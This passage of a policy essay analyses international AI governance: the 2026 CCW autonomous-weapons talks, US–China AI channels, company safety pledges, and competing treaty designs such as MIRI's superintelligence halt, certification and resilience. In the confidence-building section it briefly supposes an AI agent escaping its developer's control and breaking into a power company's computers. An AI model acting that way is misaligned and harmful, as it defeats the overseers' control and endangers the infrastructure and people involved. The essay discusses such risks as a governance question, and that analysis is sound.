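The first dispute was over Russia's demand to restrict when and how observers could speak. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted all observers confined to one slot at the end of the day, where they would have to speak "in a non-politicised manner". If any member complained that they hadn't, the whole slot would end. On 12 and 13 November, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, closed without adopting their agendas because of this demand, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). The same dispute disrupted the Review Conference when it opened on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons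 treaty* (2026).

This procedural dispute had more to do with Ukraine than with AI. The United States objected to Russia's conditions, although the two countries were on the same side about the treaty itself. The dispute still took up time in a five-day conference, and a majority vote could not settle it.

The substantive dispute was whether existing law is enough. Russia had told the September meeting that humanitarian law already fully covers weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep such weapons under human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the law. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria added that without common rules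 each country would adopt its own interpretation.

Russia is right that existing law applies. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians already breaks that law, whether a person or a machine chose the target. But the law does not specify how much a commander must know about a machine's likely behaviour before releasing it. If each state decides this for itself, even the army with the lowest standard can claim to comply.

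Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Halfway through the week the campaign group behind Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states as supporting a binding agreement or open to one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to the proposal in the closed meetings that followed:

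| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

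Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from informal conversations, but the outcome he describes matches other reports. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

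The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" determined what members were committing to. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed them to the idea that new law was needed, which Russia disputes. The new mandate requires only a document, which could turn out to be a list of good practices.

Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference also defended it as a step forward after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The critics have the better case, because the November text is only slightly more than another mandate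 to deliberate, which Austria had warned in September would settle none of the outstanding issues.

### Ways around the consensus rule

Consensus has worked in the CCW before. In 1995 its members banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army relied on them. The ban defined these weapons narrowly, by their purpose, so armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies expect a great deal from them, and because a drone may need only a software change to start choosing its own targets, a change that an inspector could not see by looking at the drone.

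States frustrated by a veto can avoid it in two ways. They can negotiate among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997 and opponents of cluster bombs did in 2008. Before the November conference, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross was already urging Norway and others to prepare a parallel process of this kind. They can also go to the UN General Assembly, where a majority decides. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus, and a few days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. In December 2024 the Assembly also voted 166 to 3, with Russia against, to call for more talks on autonomous weapons.

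Neither route can make an unwilling state join. The United States, Russia and China are all outside the landmine and cluster-bomb treaties. Supporters argue that such treaties still create a stigma that influences states outside them, and the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty despite any stigma, because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

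A ban on autonomous weapons might be worth having even if the great powers didn't join, because dozens of countries could build or buy such weapons. A treaty on frontier models would restrain almost nobody if the United States and China refused to join, because companies in those two countries develop nearly all of the strongest models. Any agreement on frontier models therefore needs the support of at least these two governments, but it doesn't have to give 126 others a veto.

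### Summit declarations

Political declarations avoid the veto problem because a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The signatories promised to study the risks together and base policies on the findings, but took on no specific duties.

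Later declarations did not build on that membership. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military use of AI at a summit in Seoul, and China declined. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive AI in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not. Governments could sign either text without harm, but they also lost nothing by refusing, which shows that the signatures were worth little.

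The more durable result of the Bletchley summit was two government institutes. Britain announced what is now its AI Security Institute at the time of the summit, and the United States set up the body that became CAISI. Much of the public evidence about frontier models' capabilities now comes from these two institutes, though neither has authority over another country's companies.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

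In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that include every region of the world. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and others, first in Geneva in July 2026 and next in New York in 2027.

The panel's job is to assess existing research in a yearly report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any. It published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a shorter thematic brief in September. An incident involving AI systems prompted the brief, so the panel can evidently respond to events between its annual reports.

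The panel cannot compel anyone to help it. It has no right to see unreleased models, question a company's staff or enter a data centre, and its members cannot recommend a treaty. Its mandate, like the Dialogue's, covers only the non-military side of AI. This limit is awkward for a dual-use technology, because the panel could assess how well a commercial model finds software flaws but not an army's use of the same model. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs, which no government has to accept.

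Such a body can still influence governments. The UN's climate panel has no power over them either, but its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the climate convention of 1992. A shared account of the danger could be even more useful for AI, because restraint depends on both leading governments taking the danger seriously. But climate scientists work mostly with data that anyone can collect, while the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. The AI panel also lacks the support of the United States, where most of those companies are based. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

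### The United States and China

The United States and China have been talking directly about AI since 2024. Officials met in Geneva that May to discuss its risks but announced no agreement. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither could later deny making it.

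The statement is short and covers the decision to fire, but not the software that might tell a president that missiles are on their way. A leader with ten minutes to act on such a warning could be in control only in name. Nobody can verify compliance, since neither country would show the other its nuclear command system. The two governments probably found it easy to agree because neither wanted to hand the decision to fire to a machine anyway. Even so, the members of the NPT could not keep a similar reference in their 2026 conference document.

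The main results of the two countries' summit in September 2026 were a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Both provide for communication, but neither limits what a country may build. The two sides met again in Shenzhen in November.

Because these understandings are so informal, it matters a great deal who announced what. The Lima statement counts as an agreement because it appears in both governments' accounts. One official's account of what the other side accepted may be accurate, but it commits neither government, and the other side can deny it or never mention it again. Talks between the two countries have often ended with one side dropping them, as when China cancelled a round of military talks on safety at sea in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

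### Promises by companies

On paper, companies have promised more than governments have. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese company now called Z.AI, agreed to publish frameworks that set out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. No summit declaration by governments has contained anything close to that promise.

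The companies set their own limits, judge for themselves whether they have reached them, and can change them. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2025 it deleted the promise from its principles, and no other company or government had standing to object.

In September 2026 leaders of AI companies went further and called for pacing the development of the technology itself. OpenAI followed in November with a proposal for common limits measured by perplexity. These calls are informative because the people making them know the newest systems and would lose revenue by slowing down. But the same people may also want a pace that their rivals must keep, and they may give up nothing by calling for restraint while other companies carry on.

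A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, much as a country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals in the payoff tables for a race. Companies could instead promise each other to slow down, but an agreement among competitors to hold back a product may break competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission. They would also need someone to check that each company kept its promise. The agreement would not bind a company in another country that had not signed it.

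Pledges have been most useful as a basis for legislation. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which makes part of the Seoul promise a legal duty for companies that do business in the state. The requirement added little burden because the leading companies were already doing this.

### Are confidence-building measures a first step?

Confidence-building measures such as an incident channel suit rivals who distrust each other, because they need no inspectors and reveal few secrets. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other, and from 1988 each notified the other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile. Such measures can outlast the arms limits they were supposed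 to support. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving launch warnings.

If an AI agent running in a Chinese data centre broke into the computers of an American power company, officials in Washington would have to guess whether Beijing had ordered an attack, a criminal had rented the machines, or a developer had lost control of its own system. A quick message through an AI channel saying that it was an accident could prevent retaliation.

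But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The channel would help much more if the two sides agreed beforehand on what the sender must also do, such as shutting the agent down within an hour and handing over records of what it did, since an attacker would be reluctant to do either. They would also have to agree on which events to report, because companies lose control of minor systems all the time and both sides would soon stop reading a channel full of trivial notices.

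A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis channels mainly make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast, and so might encourage them to take more risks. AI may be an easier case, because an agent that has escaped its developer's control could harm both countries and neither gains by letting it run.

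Some history supports the objection that such measures replace limits. Members of the biological weapons treaty have exchanged annual reports for decades and still have no inspectors. In Geneva the United States openly offered voluntary norms on autonomous weapons as an alternative to binding rules. Leaders can also present a hotline to the public as proof that they have dealt with the problem, even though the race that made it necessary continues.

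The biological example is weaker than it looks, because the United States gave other reasons for rejecting the inspection protocol in 2001, and there is little sign that the annual reports were decisive. The 1986 Stockholm agreement is a good counterexample. It committed 35 states to give each other advance notice of large military exercises in Europe and to accept inspections of them without a right of refusal. The Soviet Union had never accepted such inspections on its own territory. The following year it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had much more intrusive checks. Gorbachev's wish for better relations explains much of this, but by then both armies had practised receiving inspectors.

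Unlike a hotline, the Stockholm measures produced information that a later limit would need. By that standard, an incident channel alone would do little to bring the United States and China closer to limits on AI. Advance notice of very large training runs would do more, even if neither side could check it at first. The two governments would have to agree on how to count compute and which office should send the notice, and each would learn how closely the other's declarations matched its own intelligence. Daley's proposed agreement starts with the same declarations and adds monitoring.

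## Proposed designs for AI and the case against a nonproliferation treaty

Daley's agreement would warn the United States and China about each other's largest training runs without stopping any of them. Some researchers want a treaty that does stop them. Others think governments cannot prevent powerful AI from spreading and should prepare for it instead. Four designs cover most of this range:

| Design | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach |
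|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on superintelligence | All states, led by the US and China | Large training runs and research into better methods | Inspectors, a technical body and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| "IAEA for AI" | States with frontier developers | Projects above a set capability or amount of compute | International inspectors | Undecided |
| Certification of countries | States that want to trade in AI | Unlicensed civilian development | National regulators, with an international body auditing them | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
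| Resilience | Nobody by treaty | The damage AI can do | Governments, companies and researchers who track incidents | Ordinary national law |

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Four researchers at MIRI propose the strictest design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty and the reasons for each part. They believe developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that an unsafe one could plausibly lead to human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

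The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

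Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many university clusters. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, they perform:

16 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

The owner of 16 chips would need 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold. That seems safe only if training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, the same chips could achieve in 67 days what now takes them five years.

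The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this but consider it necessary, and they exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments would watch for it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used no new methods. The restriction on research is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a few people can work out a better algorithm without a large data centre.

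An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Its members would have to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity use and challenge inspections, and then give inspectors continuing physical access to them. States that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could act to disrupt a project, which would bring back the dangers of a policy of sabotage.

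Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing useful technology and risking the exposure of secrets. They also accept that no government is ready to sign it, so they propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Timing may be a bigger problem, because the draft controls training but leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues write that this would no longer be enough once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could automate much of AI research. A year after they published the draft, anyone could download a model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic was warning that it might soon meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The draft may already need the more invasive controls that Scher and colleagues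 hoped to avoid, though neither fact proves that a catastrophic model exists.

The 16-chip limit would help a little with such a model. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 35 H100s, but a compressed copy could fit within the limit on chips with more memory.

### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, and two colleagues suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would oversee any project above a set level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the next month that he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also cited the IAEA as an example in an interview,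 according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

These short suggestions left out most of what makes the IAEA work. Its inspectors can enter a plant because the state has signed an agreement to let them in. Governments would have to negotiate such agreements for AI, and decide what counts as a breach and how to respond to one. If an AI agency reported to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, it would face the same vetoes.

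The IAEA spends most of its effort on states without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because their companies build most of the strongest models. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that the IAEA is easier to govern because the five nuclear-weapon states share an interest in keeping the bomb from others, whereas the great powers' interests in AI diverge. The paper also warns that international inspectors inside a leading laboratory would learn how it trains its models, and so help spread the technology they were supposed to control.

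OpenAI itself now proposes something much weaker. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan the company published on 21 September 2026. The United States would lead other countries in writing technical standards, building on AI safety institutes in ten countries, including Australia and Kenya but not China. The standards could cover how to measure AI's share of AI research, when a person must review automated research, and how to report incidents. OpenAI said they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to adopt them.

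Common standards would help a future inspectorate know what to inspect for. But the plan has no inspectors, and the United States may not accept even the modest cooperation the plan proposes. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for global cooperation on 23 September. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump had told the UN a day earlier that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the country was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. An agency without the United States would have no access to several of the companies it most needed to inspect.

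### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge whether each country regulates its own AI industry well enough, instead of sending foreign inspectors into the leading laboratories. It would work like the UN's civil aviation agency, which audits how governments oversee their airlines but leaves the airlines to national regulators.

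To earn a certificate, a country would need a licensing system. One possible version would require licences for:

- developing and releasing a model that took more than about 10²⁴ FLOP to train
- companies that train models with large amounts of compute
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

Developers would describe each large project to their regulator before starting it, and data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The threshold for a model licence is the same one at which MIRI's draft bans training altogether, so this proposal would permit supervised training that MIRI's draft forbids. Trager and colleagues expect to adjust the threshold as algorithms improve.

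A country without a certificate would lose trade. Members would refuse to import products that incorporated AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. To be certified, each member would have to write these restrictions into its own law. A government would then have to change its law to avoid imposing them. This is an attractive feature because governments usually have to be persuaded to impose sanctions, and the Security Council took years to punish North Korea.

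Poorer countries could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, which would be cheaper than setting up an expert regulator. They would also have a reason to join, since membership would preserve their access to the market for chips and AI products.

The trade penalty has two weaknesses. First, it would work poorly against the largest countries. Excluding the United States or China would badly hurt the other members, and Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of one key market could start a cascade of further exits. Second, customs officers would struggle to apply the import ban. They can recognise a shipment of chips, but they can't tell by inspecting a water pump whether its designer used an uncertified model, particularly an open-weight one running on the designer's own computer.

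The plan also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues argue that civilian rules are urgent and easier to achieve, and could be a testing ground for military ones. That is reasonable, but rivals fear secret government projects most. Certification therefore looks better suited to raising standards across dozens of smaller AI industries than to restraining the two largest.

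### Strengthening defences instead

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the aim the other designs share. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change, as electricity did. They would accept the spread of capable models and focus on resilience, which means limiting the harm when something goes wrong and making shocks, such as the theft of a model, less likely to cause any harm.

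The first of Narayanan and Kapoor's four groups of resilience policies protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and capacity, for example through transparency rules and more technical expertise in government. The third prepares for particular dangers with early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think people with very different views of AI could support all of these.

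The last group is more controversial. It includes encouraging competition and open models, and dividing regulation among several bodies. They admit that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice is hard to apply to open models, because their release can't be reversed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation could make the world less safe. If only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on them, and a flaw in one model could expose every product built on it. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A country that relies on keeping dangerous models scarce may also neglect its other defences, which would leave it vulnerable if someone leaked the weights.

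Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of resilience comes from software security. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs physical supplies whether the instructions came from a model or a textbook.

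The fuzzer example is encouraging for large software companies but less so for customers who are slow to install fixes, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. Giving a hospital the same model its attacker has doesn't help much if the hospital takes months to update its equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this problem, expect a rough transition, and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places that need help.

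They also acknowledge that governments are bad at this kind of work. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while giving an order to a handful of AI companies takes a single decision. The problem is worse internationally, because nobody would have to pay for defences in countries that cannot afford them. A pathogen made in a country that does not screen orders for synthetic DNA could spread to countries that do. Resilience may therefore need its own treaties, such as one requiring every state to screen these orders.

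Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that November, when they launched a research organisation called STABL. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and still expect highly capable models to be widely available. They consider resilience the most neglected defence. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though in their first tests expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. This is sensible, because their case for adapting gradually would be much weaker if the results changed.

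### The attack on the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote the AI Frontiers essay that quotes Hassabis. They argue against the whole nuclear model and describe three differences between AI and nuclear technology.

The first difference is how widely people use each technology. Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important effect on international politics has been the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry and is not itself a weapon. This is a strong argument against restricting AI in general, because doing so would sacrifice enormous benefits. It is a weaker argument against limiting a few of the largest training runs, which would not affect most existing uses.

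The second factor is how easily a technology's essential inputs can be withheld. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and Horowitz and Kahn find no equivalent for AI. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, China is learning to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls provide a "window of time" before competitors catch up but cannot stop the technology from spreading. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a short time, which supports this conclusion.

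The third difference Horowitz and Kahn identify is that even one old nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas a slightly better AI model usually brings only a slightly larger advantage. AI therefore has no obvious threshold for a treaty to enforce. They accept that superintelligence could be an exception, but call it an "ambiguous and unproven concept". Supporters of a halt are worried about that exception, so this part of the argument will persuade only people who already doubt superintelligence.

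Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. That is a fair description of the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not of the whole system. States also held back from building the bomb because they were reassured about their neighbours or protected by an ally, and neither reason depends on uranium being scarce. Horowitz and Kahn show that denying supplies will work less well for AI, but they say little about whether countries might agree to limits that suit them.

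Horowitz and Kahn would rather extend bodies that already set standards, such as the agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications, and let existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. They fear that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from these more practical efforts. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the nuclear model two years earlier.

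Another common objection is that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* agrees, but calls the usual story about Hiroshima too simple. The dates support this, since governments took 23 years after the bombing to finish the NPT, and four more countries built the bomb in that time. A disaster might make an AI agreement more likely, but it would not be enough by itself.

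### Would a rival sign and cheat?

Many security sceptics worry more that an agreement would restrain only their own side than that it would fail. They point to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme and expect China to cheat on an AI agreement in the same way. A secret project under an authoritarian government would also face less risk from journalists, courts and its own employees than an American company would.

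MIRI's low limit shows how much a cheat could gain. Suppose a country hid 4,000 H100s, which would draw about 5.6 megawatts. In a year they could perform:

4,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is fifty times the legal limit, from a site much smaller than a modern AI data centre. But the draft lets everyone keep their existing models, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The cheat's first year of work might therefore produce only a model similar to those its rival already had. The danger would grow if the cheat's researchers also improved their methods in secret. If those methods became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could do the work of nine times as many after two years, so finding the researchers would be as important as finding the chips.

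Supporters of a treaty can also reply that, without one, the rival would be doing the same work openly with hundreds of thousands of chips. This is true, and it addresses the concern of people who mainly fear losing control of AI, since an agreement that one side breaks may still reduce the total amount of dangerous development. It does not address the concern of people who mainly fear China, because the same agreement may leave the honest side relatively worse off. Better inspections would help with both concerns.

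The Soviet example is strong evidence against relying on promises that nobody checks, but weaker evidence against a treaty with continuous access to data centres. A cautious government could also begin with an agreement, such as Daley's, that would do it little harm if the other side cheated.

### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and many reject copying any single institution. The research on domestic safety is more optimistic. It borrows practices that don't depend on AI resembling uranium, such as requiring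 operators to show in advance that a risk is below an agreed level.

Hatz's main reply to critics is that comparing the two technologies can be useful even where they differ. The comparison can supply concepts for thinking about rivalry, help people avoid methods that failed, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss.

In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. One study in the review contrasts this with the NPT, which became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. China would probably reject an AI treaty that froze an American lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

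The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret before the Second World War, with limited success, and Soviet spies later penetrated the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not count on leaving safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because even with wartime security, their rivals would be close behind and they would have little time for it.

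The comparison has also inspired designs that need less intrusive inspection. Under one, "NPT+", a limited number of states would have advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits with the rest. Hatz notes the objection that such arrangements divide the world into privileged and excluded countries, as the nuclear treaty does.

The review is better evidence of how researchers use the nuclear comparison than of whether they should. Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth or making recommendations. Someone who thought nuclear history irrelevant would have little reason to write a paper that qualified. Still, the basic reply to Horowitz and Kahn is sound. Inspectors can use the IAEA's random sampling and tamper-evident seals on chips, though neither would help them find a copied model.

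### Where the two sides part

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" result at 10% or more, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures are personal judgements, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. They want policies that would do little harm if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

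They are right about the numbers, but the lack of a good estimate doesn't make the danger small. Governments had no record of nuclear wars from which to calculate the risk of one, yet they spent heavily on preventing it. The uncertainty is a reason to start with measures that both sides support, such as incident reports and whistleblower protection. It doesn't settle whether to add a halt, which might be essential if the fear is justified but would sacrifice a great deal if it is mistaken.

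The sides also disagree about whether defence can keep up with attack. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive unless that balance changes. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, to be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They add that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may get the new tools before defenders have finished their repairs. Both sides could be right about different dangers, since a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes much longer to make and deliver.

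Finally, they differ on how long denial can last and how much the delay helps. Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, though they accept that defenders could use early access to prepare. A restriction that delays attackers by five months would halve the period of danger if defenders need ten months to repair their systems, but would shorten it by only about a seventh if they need three years.

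Scher and colleagues want a delay of decades because they think making superintelligence safe could take that long. Their own figures on algorithms imply that limits on chips could not hold for nearly that long unless governments also stopped the research. Stopping it would make their treaty far more intrusive than any existing nonproliferation agreement, and a government would probably accept it only if it believed the alternative could be extinction.
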